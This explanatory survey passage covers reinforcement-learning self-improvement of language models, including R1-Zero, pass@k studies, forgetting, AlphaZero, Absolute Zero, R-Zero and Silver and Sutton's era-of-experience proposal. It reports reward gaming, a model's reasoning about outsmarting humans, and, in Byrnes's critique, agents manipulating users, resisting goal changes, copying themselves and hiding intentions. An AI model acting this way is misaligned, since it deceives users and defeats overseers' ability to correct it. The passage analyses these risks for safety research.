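These methods work because a right answer is often easier to recognise than to produce. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, but filling it in takes much longer. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define this gap formally. Let Q(q, y), between 0 and 1, be the quality of answer y to question q. A model's generative ability is the average quality of a single answer:

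G = E[Q(q, y)]

Now let the model write N answers and let a selector choose one of them, y*. The average quality of the chosen answer is

V(N) = E[Q(q, y*)]

There is a generation–verification gap if V(N) − G is greater than 0 for some N. In the definition by Motwani and colleagues, the model itself does the selecting, but the same formula works with an external verifier. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering a question correctly and the verifier never makes a mistake. Then G = 0.25, and with eight answers to choose from

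V(8) = 1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

Training on the selected answers moves the model's single-answer performance towards that 0.90. If the model improves, the next round starts from a higher G, and the model may begin to solve questions that it almost never got right before.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three types of gap. The computational gap occurs in problems such as mathematics and programming, where finding a solution is hard but checking one gives a clear result. (Computer scientists widely believe that such problems exist, and a proof that P ≠ NP would confirm it.) The factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. The aesthetic gap is the difference between writing a good story and preferring one, and nobody can measure it objectively. Checkable rewards mostly exploit the computational gap.

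A verifier can check an answer without being able to solve the problem. For a competition question, it checks only the final number, so the model's reasoning can take a form that no human wrote down. DeepSeek left out human-written solutions when it trained R1-Zero because it hypothesized that they might limit what the model would explore.

Training a model with an external check doesn't necessarily teach it to check answers itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models to solve mathematics problems and then asked them to judge another model's solutions. After this training, accuracy at judging went from 45.6% to 46.0% in the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% in the middle one, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% in the largest. When they instead rewarded the models only for judging their own answers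 correctly, using an answer key to score the judgments, the models became better judges. They also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and the largest did so with about a quarter of the tokens.

### How little each rollout teaches

A pass-or-fail reward can convey at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one result is

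H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals one bit when the success rate p is ½, but only about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. At that rate, a success conveys 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure conveys only about 0.01 bits because it was almost certain. GRPO makes even less use of rare successes when groups are small. With eight answers per question and a 1% success rate, 92% of groups contain no right answer and produce no update.

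A written solution conveys far more information. DeepSeek later fine-tuned R1 on examples that averaged 5,355 tokens. If the model's average surprisal were half a bit per token, each example would contain about 2,700 bits, though many of them would concern wording rather than mathematics.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. Its verifier marked each answer right or wrong, which gives at most one bit per answer, or roughly two-thirds of a megabyte in total, to improve a model with 671 billion parameters. That is too little information to specify the reasoning in any detail, so the verifier's results selected among lines of reasoning that the model had produced itself.

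This is why such loops start from a pretrained model. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a given ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so in practice it would never earn a reward. DeepSeek similarly says that its base model could generate plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to choose from because its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

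### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the best-known public demonstration of this method. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning first and then its answer. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct result and using the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long training runs.

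At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. DeepSeek kept the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but made it small and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model could change more than how much it could change overall.

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Average accuracy on single answers rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end, above the average human competitor. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports 71.0%, the final figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper.) Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Some later training loops use such a majority vote as the reward when there is no answer key.

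The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the course of training, although the model was not rewarded for length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Some of the late improvement therefore came from the engineers' change to this limit.

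R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several further stages to fix this. A reward for sticking to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its scores.

It is also unclear how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add any deliberately. The base model may have learned ways of reasoning from those answers before reinforcement learning began.

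According to *Predictable GRPO* (2026), the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Other laboratories soon adopted the method. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher suggested that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

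### More compute and longer tasks

Developers have since used much more compute for this stage. *Predictable GRPO* reports that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on how much it improves performance.

For pretraining, developers can forecast a large run from small ones fairly well. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues proposed in 2025 that performance follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat as it approaches a ceiling. They found that the early part of a reward curve could predict final accuracy, as *CoScale-RL* (2026) notes. If s is the share of the possible gain that a run has achieved after compute C, the curve is

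s / (1 − s) = (C / C½)ᴮ

where C½ is the compute needed for half of the gain and B determines how steep the curve is. With B = 1, going from 10% of the gain to 90% takes 81 times as much compute.

The ceiling is the hardest part of the curve to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that performance levels off only after very long training, so most runs under a fixed budget cover only the early part of the curve. In those runs, a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text, was a good guide to its performance after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. The ceiling could be estimated only for models with 20 million parameters, where it was also predictable from the pretraining loss.

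Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived S-shaped and straight-line growth from a simplified model of how training shifts a policy between strategies. How reliably their fitted curves predicted later performance depended on the training questions and the kind of test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments. One reason for doubt is that the data change as the model improves. In Craftax, a survival game, fitted laws were accurate, but no single straight-line law (on logarithmic axes) described the best use of compute throughout training.

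Long tasks make the shortage of information worse. A mathematics answer may take minutes to write and an instant to check. If an agent spends six hours on each attempt at a software project and succeeds 10% of the time, each result conveys 0.47 bits on average. Running attempts in parallel saves time but not compute. The same advantage is also assigned to thousands of actions, most of which may not have influenced the result.

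Tests of software projects took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them when training R1, and R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering. DeepSeek proposed running the tests in the background while training continued, or going back to expert iteration. A shortage of tasks can also limit training, as it may have limited reinforcement learning in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

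Having a verifier score each intermediate step can help. GRPO can then set a step's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow, so an action no longer gets credit for what happened before it. But the verifier must judge whether an unfinished task is going well, which is often harder than testing the finished result.

### Does the loop create new abilities?

Since the reward only selects among answers that the model wrote, reinforcement learning might just make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. If it answers question q correctly with probability p(q), then

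pass@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − p(q))ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows what share of questions the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two questions. Before training, the model gets the first right 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it gets the first right 90% of the time and never gets the second right. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

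In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training mainly made the models more likely to use reasoning they already had. Other groups replied that much longer training also increased pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, which suggested that early experiments had stopped too soon.

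Cheng and colleagues found both results when they trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common outcome, especially in mathematics, was higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The results also depended on the training questions. Adding 5,000 programming problems reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's pass@1024 on a programming test.

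They also compared the strategies Qwen used before and after training on mathematics, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, for example, all of the base model's answers compared every pair of items directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

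This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show in their theoretical model that changes in how often a model uses its existing strategies are enough to explain both outcomes. Pass@k rises if training makes rare but valid strategies more common, and falls if training suppresses the only strategy that works for some questions.

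*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that a model practises simple sub-tasks it can already do and combines them into lines of reasoning that the base model never produced. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 59% of the time.

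Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a sense it could always have written the solution. But getting that solution from the base model would have taken an impractical number of attempts, and a change from one success in 100,000 to more than one in two makes the model useful for a new task. The practical question is how rare a success can be before training stops finding and strengthening it.

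Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in individual answers the improvement occurs. Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GRPO raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token whenever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the full gain.

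The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, produced 35% of the gain. Most of the rest came from the trained model's later choices. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy was 14.7%.

They also tested whether the improvement came only from strengthening the base model's existing preferences. A sampling method that sharpens the base model's probabilities gained 2 to 4 percentage points on an easier mathematics test, where reinforcement learning gained about 13. It gave no consistent improvement on the AIME problems. The training had therefore taught the model to make a few choices that it would not otherwise have favoured.

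The experiment suggests that the loss of variety is partly avoidable. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Generating answers this way takes a lot of compute, because both models have to process every token.

The runs in these 2026 experiments were fairly small. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps on about 1.6 million answers, less than a third of R1-Zero's total, and Zhang and colleagues used a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as R1-Zero. The experiments show that a loop can raise accuracy mostly by reweighting what a model already does, but a much longer run might do more than that.

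### Does learning from its own answers protect what a model already knows?

Training a model on a new task often damages its other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less of it than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. In each case they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. As performance on the new task improved, scores on older abilities hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

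Their explanation is that a model trained on its own answers stays closer to where it started. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

This is zero if each answer has the same probability under p as under q, and grows as the two distributions become more different. In an experiment small enough to run to completion, the researchers trained a network to identify whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network output a digit, and any digit with the same parity as the handwritten one counted as correct.

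Suppose the network sees a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. It gives "4" a probability of 40%, "8" 10%, and the odd digits 50% between them. Keeping only its correct answers gives 80% for "4" and 20% for "8", the same 4:1 ratio as before. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If a supervised dataset instead labels every even digit "8", the network has to move all its probability there, and the divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. Both methods make the network always correct here, but the supervised labels change it much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a policy's own answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original, and that under simplifying assumptions policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-correct policy.

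In the digit experiment, the divergence predicted how much the network forgot about how to recognise clothes, an older task, regardless of the training method. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models it accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

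The benefit seemed to depend more on where the answers came from than on whether wrong ones were penalised. Training only on the model's own correct answers, as in expert iteration, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. Penalising wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Later work has weakened this conclusion. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a case where the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities even though its KL divergence was larger, so the distance between outputs doesn't always predict forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that on-policy data usually help, but it found in a simplified setting that supervised training can cause less forgetting if the original policy has only one main way of answering.

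Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the same mathematics training improved one model and harmed the other on many unrelated tests. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found losses even on the questions used for training. In mathematics, the model kept learning to solve more of these questions but lost the ability to solve others, which limited the overall improvement.

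Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, where they argue that much of the reported damage came from the settings used for supervised fine-tuning. They repeated earlier experiments with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller. On the tool-use task, these changes lowered the score by 1 percentage point but preserved 9 points more of the model's older abilities. In a separate comparison using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, well-tuned supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task with almost no forgetting.

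Their main comparison is with self-distillation, an on-policy method without a verifier, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that can see a worked example. With good settings, the two methods performed about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on older abilities, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked well across a wider range of learning rates.

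Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause severe forgetting, and comparisons with settings chosen only for the new task exaggerate the difference. On-policy training still seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, especially when the new task requires a large change. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with actual reinforcement learning in only a few cases, so it is unclear how much of the advantage Shenfeld and colleagues measured would remain after equally careful tuning.

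## Self-play and tasks that the model sets itself

A fixed set of problems teaches a model less as the model gets better at it. Suppose a model writes eight answers to each of 1,000 problems and is trained with GRPO, which updates the weights only on problems where some answers are right and others wrong. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each answer right, about 992 of the problems produce an update. If it has a 99% chance, only about 77 do. People would have to keep writing harder problems, and they may not be able to keep up with a strong enough model.

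When a model supplies its own opponent or tasks, the difficulty can rise with its ability, but training still needs a way to judge the results. The rules of a board game determine who won, programming tasks can be checked by running the code, and some recent systems rely on a majority vote among the model's own answers.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For any position its neural network gives a probability P(a) for each legal move a, and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. Training repeats one cycle:

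1. Before each move, AlphaZero searches ahead by simulating hundreds of lines of play.
2. It counts how often the search tried each move, turns the counts into new probabilities π(a), and picks its actual move from those.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. For the positions in the game, training moves P towards π and v towards z.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

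At each position in the search, AlphaZero follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability and few visits. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates as most probable, then relies more and more on the values it finds.

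Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, because giving up the queen usually loses. In this position, the search finds that the sacrifice forces checkmate and uses 600 of its 800 simulations on it, so the new training target for that move is 75%. After training, the network gives similar sacrifices a higher probability, and later searches can use more of their simulations to look further ahead. This is similar to picking the best of eight answers and training on it, except that a search picks the move.

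The rules of a game determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won, so a program can score millions of games exactly, without human judgment. Winning is also the aim of the game, so the reward is not a proxy. AlphaZero had the rules from the start and used them in every search, although Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, writes that it was never taught them. A later DeepMind system, MuZero, learned its own model of the game to search with. AlphaZero had no examples of human play, and nobody had to design an opponent for it, because a copy of the current network is always about as strong as the network itself.

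Mathematics comes close to this when it is written in a formal language, because a program can then check every step. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike a game, which comes with a starting position, mathematics needs a supply of statements to prove, and a proof checker doesn't help choose them.

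### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write its own programming puzzles and used Python to check its answers. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in the early 2000s described one agent inventing questions for another to answer. In their version, a single model both proposes and solves the puzzles.

Every puzzle has a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one. In a *deduction* task the solver sees the program and the input 3, and must predict 7. In an *abduction* task it sees the program and the output 7, and must find an input that produces it. In an *induction* task it sees examples of inputs and outputs with a short description, and must write the program. A round of training goes like this:

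1. The proposer sees a few earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives a different output the second time. Otherwise, Python's output becomes the correct answer.
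3. The model tries to solve the puzzle, and Python checks the attempt. In abduction, any input that gives the right output counts. In induction, the solver's program must also work on examples that it hasn't seen.
4. A single update trains the model on its rewards in both roles.

The researchers supplied only one puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged, and even that was optional.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If k of n attempts are correct, the proposer earns

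1 − k/n, or 0 if k = 0

so it earns nothing for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right. People often describe such rewards as highest when the solver succeeds half the time, but this one pays most when the solver succeeds exactly once. The proposer can't aim for exactly one success, however. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

because the proposer loses its whole reward whenever all n attempts fail. With eight attempts, this gives:

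| Solver's true chance of success | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 (the highest) |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

With 64 attempts the best chance of success would be about 6%, so the number of attempts partly determines how hard the puzzles get.

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but it measures difficulty, and a puzzle can be difficult without teaching the solver anything. Suppose a program returns a digit from deep in the decimal expansion of π, and the solver can only guess. It will be right about one time in ten. The proposer's average reward is then 0.47, nearly as much as for a puzzle that the solver gets right half the time. Running the program in Python ensures that the answer is correct but doesn't test whether the solver can learn from the puzzle.

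### What Absolute Zero achieved

The tests used human-written coding and mathematics problems that played no part in the training:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
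| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The model improved more at mathematics than at coding, even though it was trained only on code. Larger Qwen models gained more. On tasks similar to those they were trained on, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving beyond 200 training steps, while the smallest model levelled off.

The 7-billion-parameter coder's average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. This narrow lead comes from being fairly good at both subjects. Several models trained on human-selected mathematics problems did better in mathematics, and the best of them scored 45.8 against the coder's 39.1. Some of the tests are also small. The coder's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on the 2024 AIME means it solved six problems instead of two.

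This training raised the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 39.8 to 46.8. That gain looks less surprising given that the developer's ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 46.7. The self-set puzzles may therefore have brought out a good deal of ability that the model already had from pretraining. The "zero" in the name refers only to the training puzzles, since the starting models had been trained on enormous amounts of human text and code.

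Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the general-purpose model. When they trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4, which kept 5.6 of the 7 points of improvement. Removing the earlier puzzles that the proposer normally sees lowered the average by 3 points, as did removing induction tasks. In this experiment, variety seems to have mattered more than rewarding the proposer for finding the right difficulty.

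The Llama model sometimes wrote alarming text while reasoning. In one example, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One such passage is weak evidence that training gave the model this goal, but nobody had asked the model to write it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training loop still needs human oversight even when humans write none of the tasks.

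### R-Zero and its successors

In Huang and colleagues' R-Zero, also from 2025, a *challenger* writes questions and a *solver* answers each one several times. There is no outside judge, so the solver's most common answer becomes the label, even if it is wrong. Training alternates between the two roles. GRPO updates the challenger with the solver frozen, and then the solver trains on the challenger's questions with the challenger frozen.

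*Learning What to Practice* and *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, both of which build on R-Zero, give the formula for the challenger's reward. If s is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one, the reward is

1 − 2 |s − ½|

This peaks at 50% agreement, which is different from 50% success. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) also describes R-Zero's penalty for repetition, which groups the questions in a batch by how much their wording overlaps. Without something like it, a challenger could repeatedly generate one question of the right difficulty.

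Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving one answer five times, another three times and a third twice. The challenger earns the full reward of 1. If the answer given three times is correct, the solver trains towards the answer it gave five times, which is wrong, and nothing outside the model corrects the error. If agreement were a good estimate of accuracy, about half of the labels would be wrong on the questions that earn the challenger the most. A question with two reasonable readings can also earn the full reward.

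One remedy is to filter the questions. *V-Zero* (2026), which applies the idea to questions about images, keeps only those on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree. This removes the least reliable labels and the questions that are too easy, but a wrong answer can still win 80% of the vote.

Other successors change the challenger's reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for disagreement between several versions of the solver, which could pick out questions that each version answers confidently but differently. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that uncertainty is a poor guide for teaching a model to use tools. A question may confuse the solver even if no tool would help, and practising on it won't teach the solver when to use a tool.

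A third approach brings back outside evidence. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver start as copies of one model and learn to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer writes questions that take different numbers of steps to answer. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it moves on to harder ones. No person writes the questions or answers, but the search results give both of them information that the model didn't produce. *J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge that evolves along with the challenger and solver.

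Chen and colleagues rank the signals used in such loops from strongest (formal verifiers) to weakest (a model's unaided assessment of itself). In their survey, systems with stronger signals showed stronger self-improvement. This pattern fits the contrast between Absolute Zero and R-Zero, but it comes from comparing published work, not from an experiment that varied only the signal. Relying on strong signals also restricts the subject matter, since running Python code can't establish how good an essay is.

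### The era of experience

Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Sutton, a pioneer of the field, want to extend this kind of learning from games to the real world. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that human data is running out as a source of improvement in mathematics, programming and science, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries they haven't made. It argues that any fixed method of generating artificial data will also fall behind, so the data must improve as the agent does, which happens if the agent learns from interacting with its surroundings.

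Silver and Sutton think such agents should operate in long *streams* of experience. Most language models handle a short conversation and carry little over to the next. An agent in a stream could follow someone's health for months, or pursue a scientific question for years, and accept a setback now for a better result later. It would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as text, and could reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

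The agent's rewards would be *grounded*, meaning that they come from the consequences of its actions. If someone bakes a cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded even though it comes from a person, whereas an expert's rating of the recipe alone is prejudgement. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits an agent to strategies that the expert can already appreciate. Many grounded signals are available, such as exam results, heart rate, profits, energy use and the strength of a material.

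An agent that maximised only one of these would be hard to direct, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that the user can steer. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and produce the reward. For "improve my fitness", a simple version might be

reward = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent learns to increase this reward, while a slower process adjusts the weights w to make the user more satisfied. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. A small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of autonomous learning, and if the formula produced bad results, the slower process would adjust it in response to the user's complaints.

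They accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that abandoning human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. They also see safety benefits. An agent could notice that it was causing distress and change course, people could correct a bad reward gradually, and real experiments take time, which may slow any self-improvement.

That last point is also a difficulty for the proposal. At a panel discussion that Harris reported, the physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well where experiments are fast and practically free, as in Go. Another physicist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, said that a single error in steering the proton beam at CERN could melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method suits areas where an agent can learn from small mistakes before it makes a big one.

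### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but thinks the proposed reward function would produce a dangerous agent. Byrnes works on the alignment of this type of system.

One problem is that an agent can raise its reward in ways the user doesn't want. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into reporting satisfaction. On this view, bi-level optimisation doesn't help, because it only chooses among reward functions that are all unsafe.

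The agent may come to pursue something other than its reward. It chooses plans using a learned estimate of their value, which can be wrong in new situations. Byrnes compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned values reject it in advance, even though taking it would be rewarding. An AI that valued its current goals could similarly act to stop anyone from changing them. Training would correct the estimate after a bad plan, but that would be too late if the plan was for the AI to copy itself to another computer.

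Silver and Sutton rely on people to correct the reward along the way. Byrnes grants that this works today, since developers can switch off a misbehaving agent, change the reward and try again. But a sufficiently good planner would foresee the correction, see it as an obstacle, and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Byrnes also doesn't expect such an agent to be kind by default. A language model picks up human habits by imitating human text, but an agent that learns mainly from reward could understand people very well without caring about them.

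Byrnes's argument is strongest against the claim that user feedback will keep correcting the reward, because that claim assumes the agent will allow the correction. His claim that every available reward function is unsafe is harder to establish. He supports it with examples and challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function that he can't show to be unsafe. He thinks a safe one probably exists, but that nobody has found it.

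A commenter on the post suggested that developers may have to solve much of the problem before they can build very capable agents, because an agent that games its tests doesn't acquire the skills they measure. Byrnes replied that a person could press a reward button only after the results were in, for instance when the money had reached the bank. This would train a capable agent without giving it good intentions, and it would stop working once the agent could seize the button. They disagreed mainly about how often people can tell that a job was done well.

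Silver had discussed the danger of a badly chosen goal on DeepMind's podcast. He suggested that human distress signals could redirect the agent, but added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". Sutton replied to Byrnes on X. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his wider view that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", which he thinks would stifle cooperation. That argument is about who should control AI and doesn't address whether the proposed reward function would work.

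### The new companies

Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud as its computing supplier, with access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it was valued at $5 billion and had added six "cofounders", several of them from DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The valuation and the hires are not evidence that the method works outside games.

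Sutton started Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview on the investor Sequoia Capital's podcast, they say they are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. These are ambitions, and to demonstrate them they would have to show a large system learning for a long time without losing what it knew.

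They also reject the idea that artificial data can replace experience. Javed argues that human experts still have to decide which artificial data are useful. For example, engineers who train a self-driving car in a simulator keep finding ways it differs from real roads and fixing the simulator by hand. He would rather the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. Sutton adds that the world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it, partly because it contains other minds.

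Absolute Zero answers only part of this objection. Its model writes the puzzles, so no expert has to, but people chose Python, the three kinds of puzzle and the reward formula. The model could train on these puzzles indefinitely without learning how a motor wears out or what a customer wants.

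## Models that grade their own answers

Absolute Zero's model wrote its own puzzles, but Python determined the right answers. For many questions no program can do that, and sometimes nobody knows the answer. Some researchers have therefore replaced the outside verifier with the model's own judgement. They reward an answer if it matches the one the model gives most often, if the model is confident in it, or if the model marks it highly when asked to act as a judge.

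### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a majority vote as the only reward. R-Zero takes the same vote on questions that the model invents, while their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), uses ordinary mathematics problems with the answers hidden. Each step goes like this:

1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
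2. For each problem, the most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Every solution that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The training program updates the weights as if the labels had come from an answer key.

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. A vote over many samples is then almost certain to pick the right answer, even though most of the samples are wrong, and training on the winning answer moves the model's success rate from 40% towards 100%. The model then has a generation–verification gap without an outside verifier. But the vote can also pick a common mistake, as in R-Zero.

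Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets and tested it on competition problems that weren't in them. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with each of the three training sets. With two of them, it matched the best result of the same algorithm trained on true answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy with true answers, and then fell.

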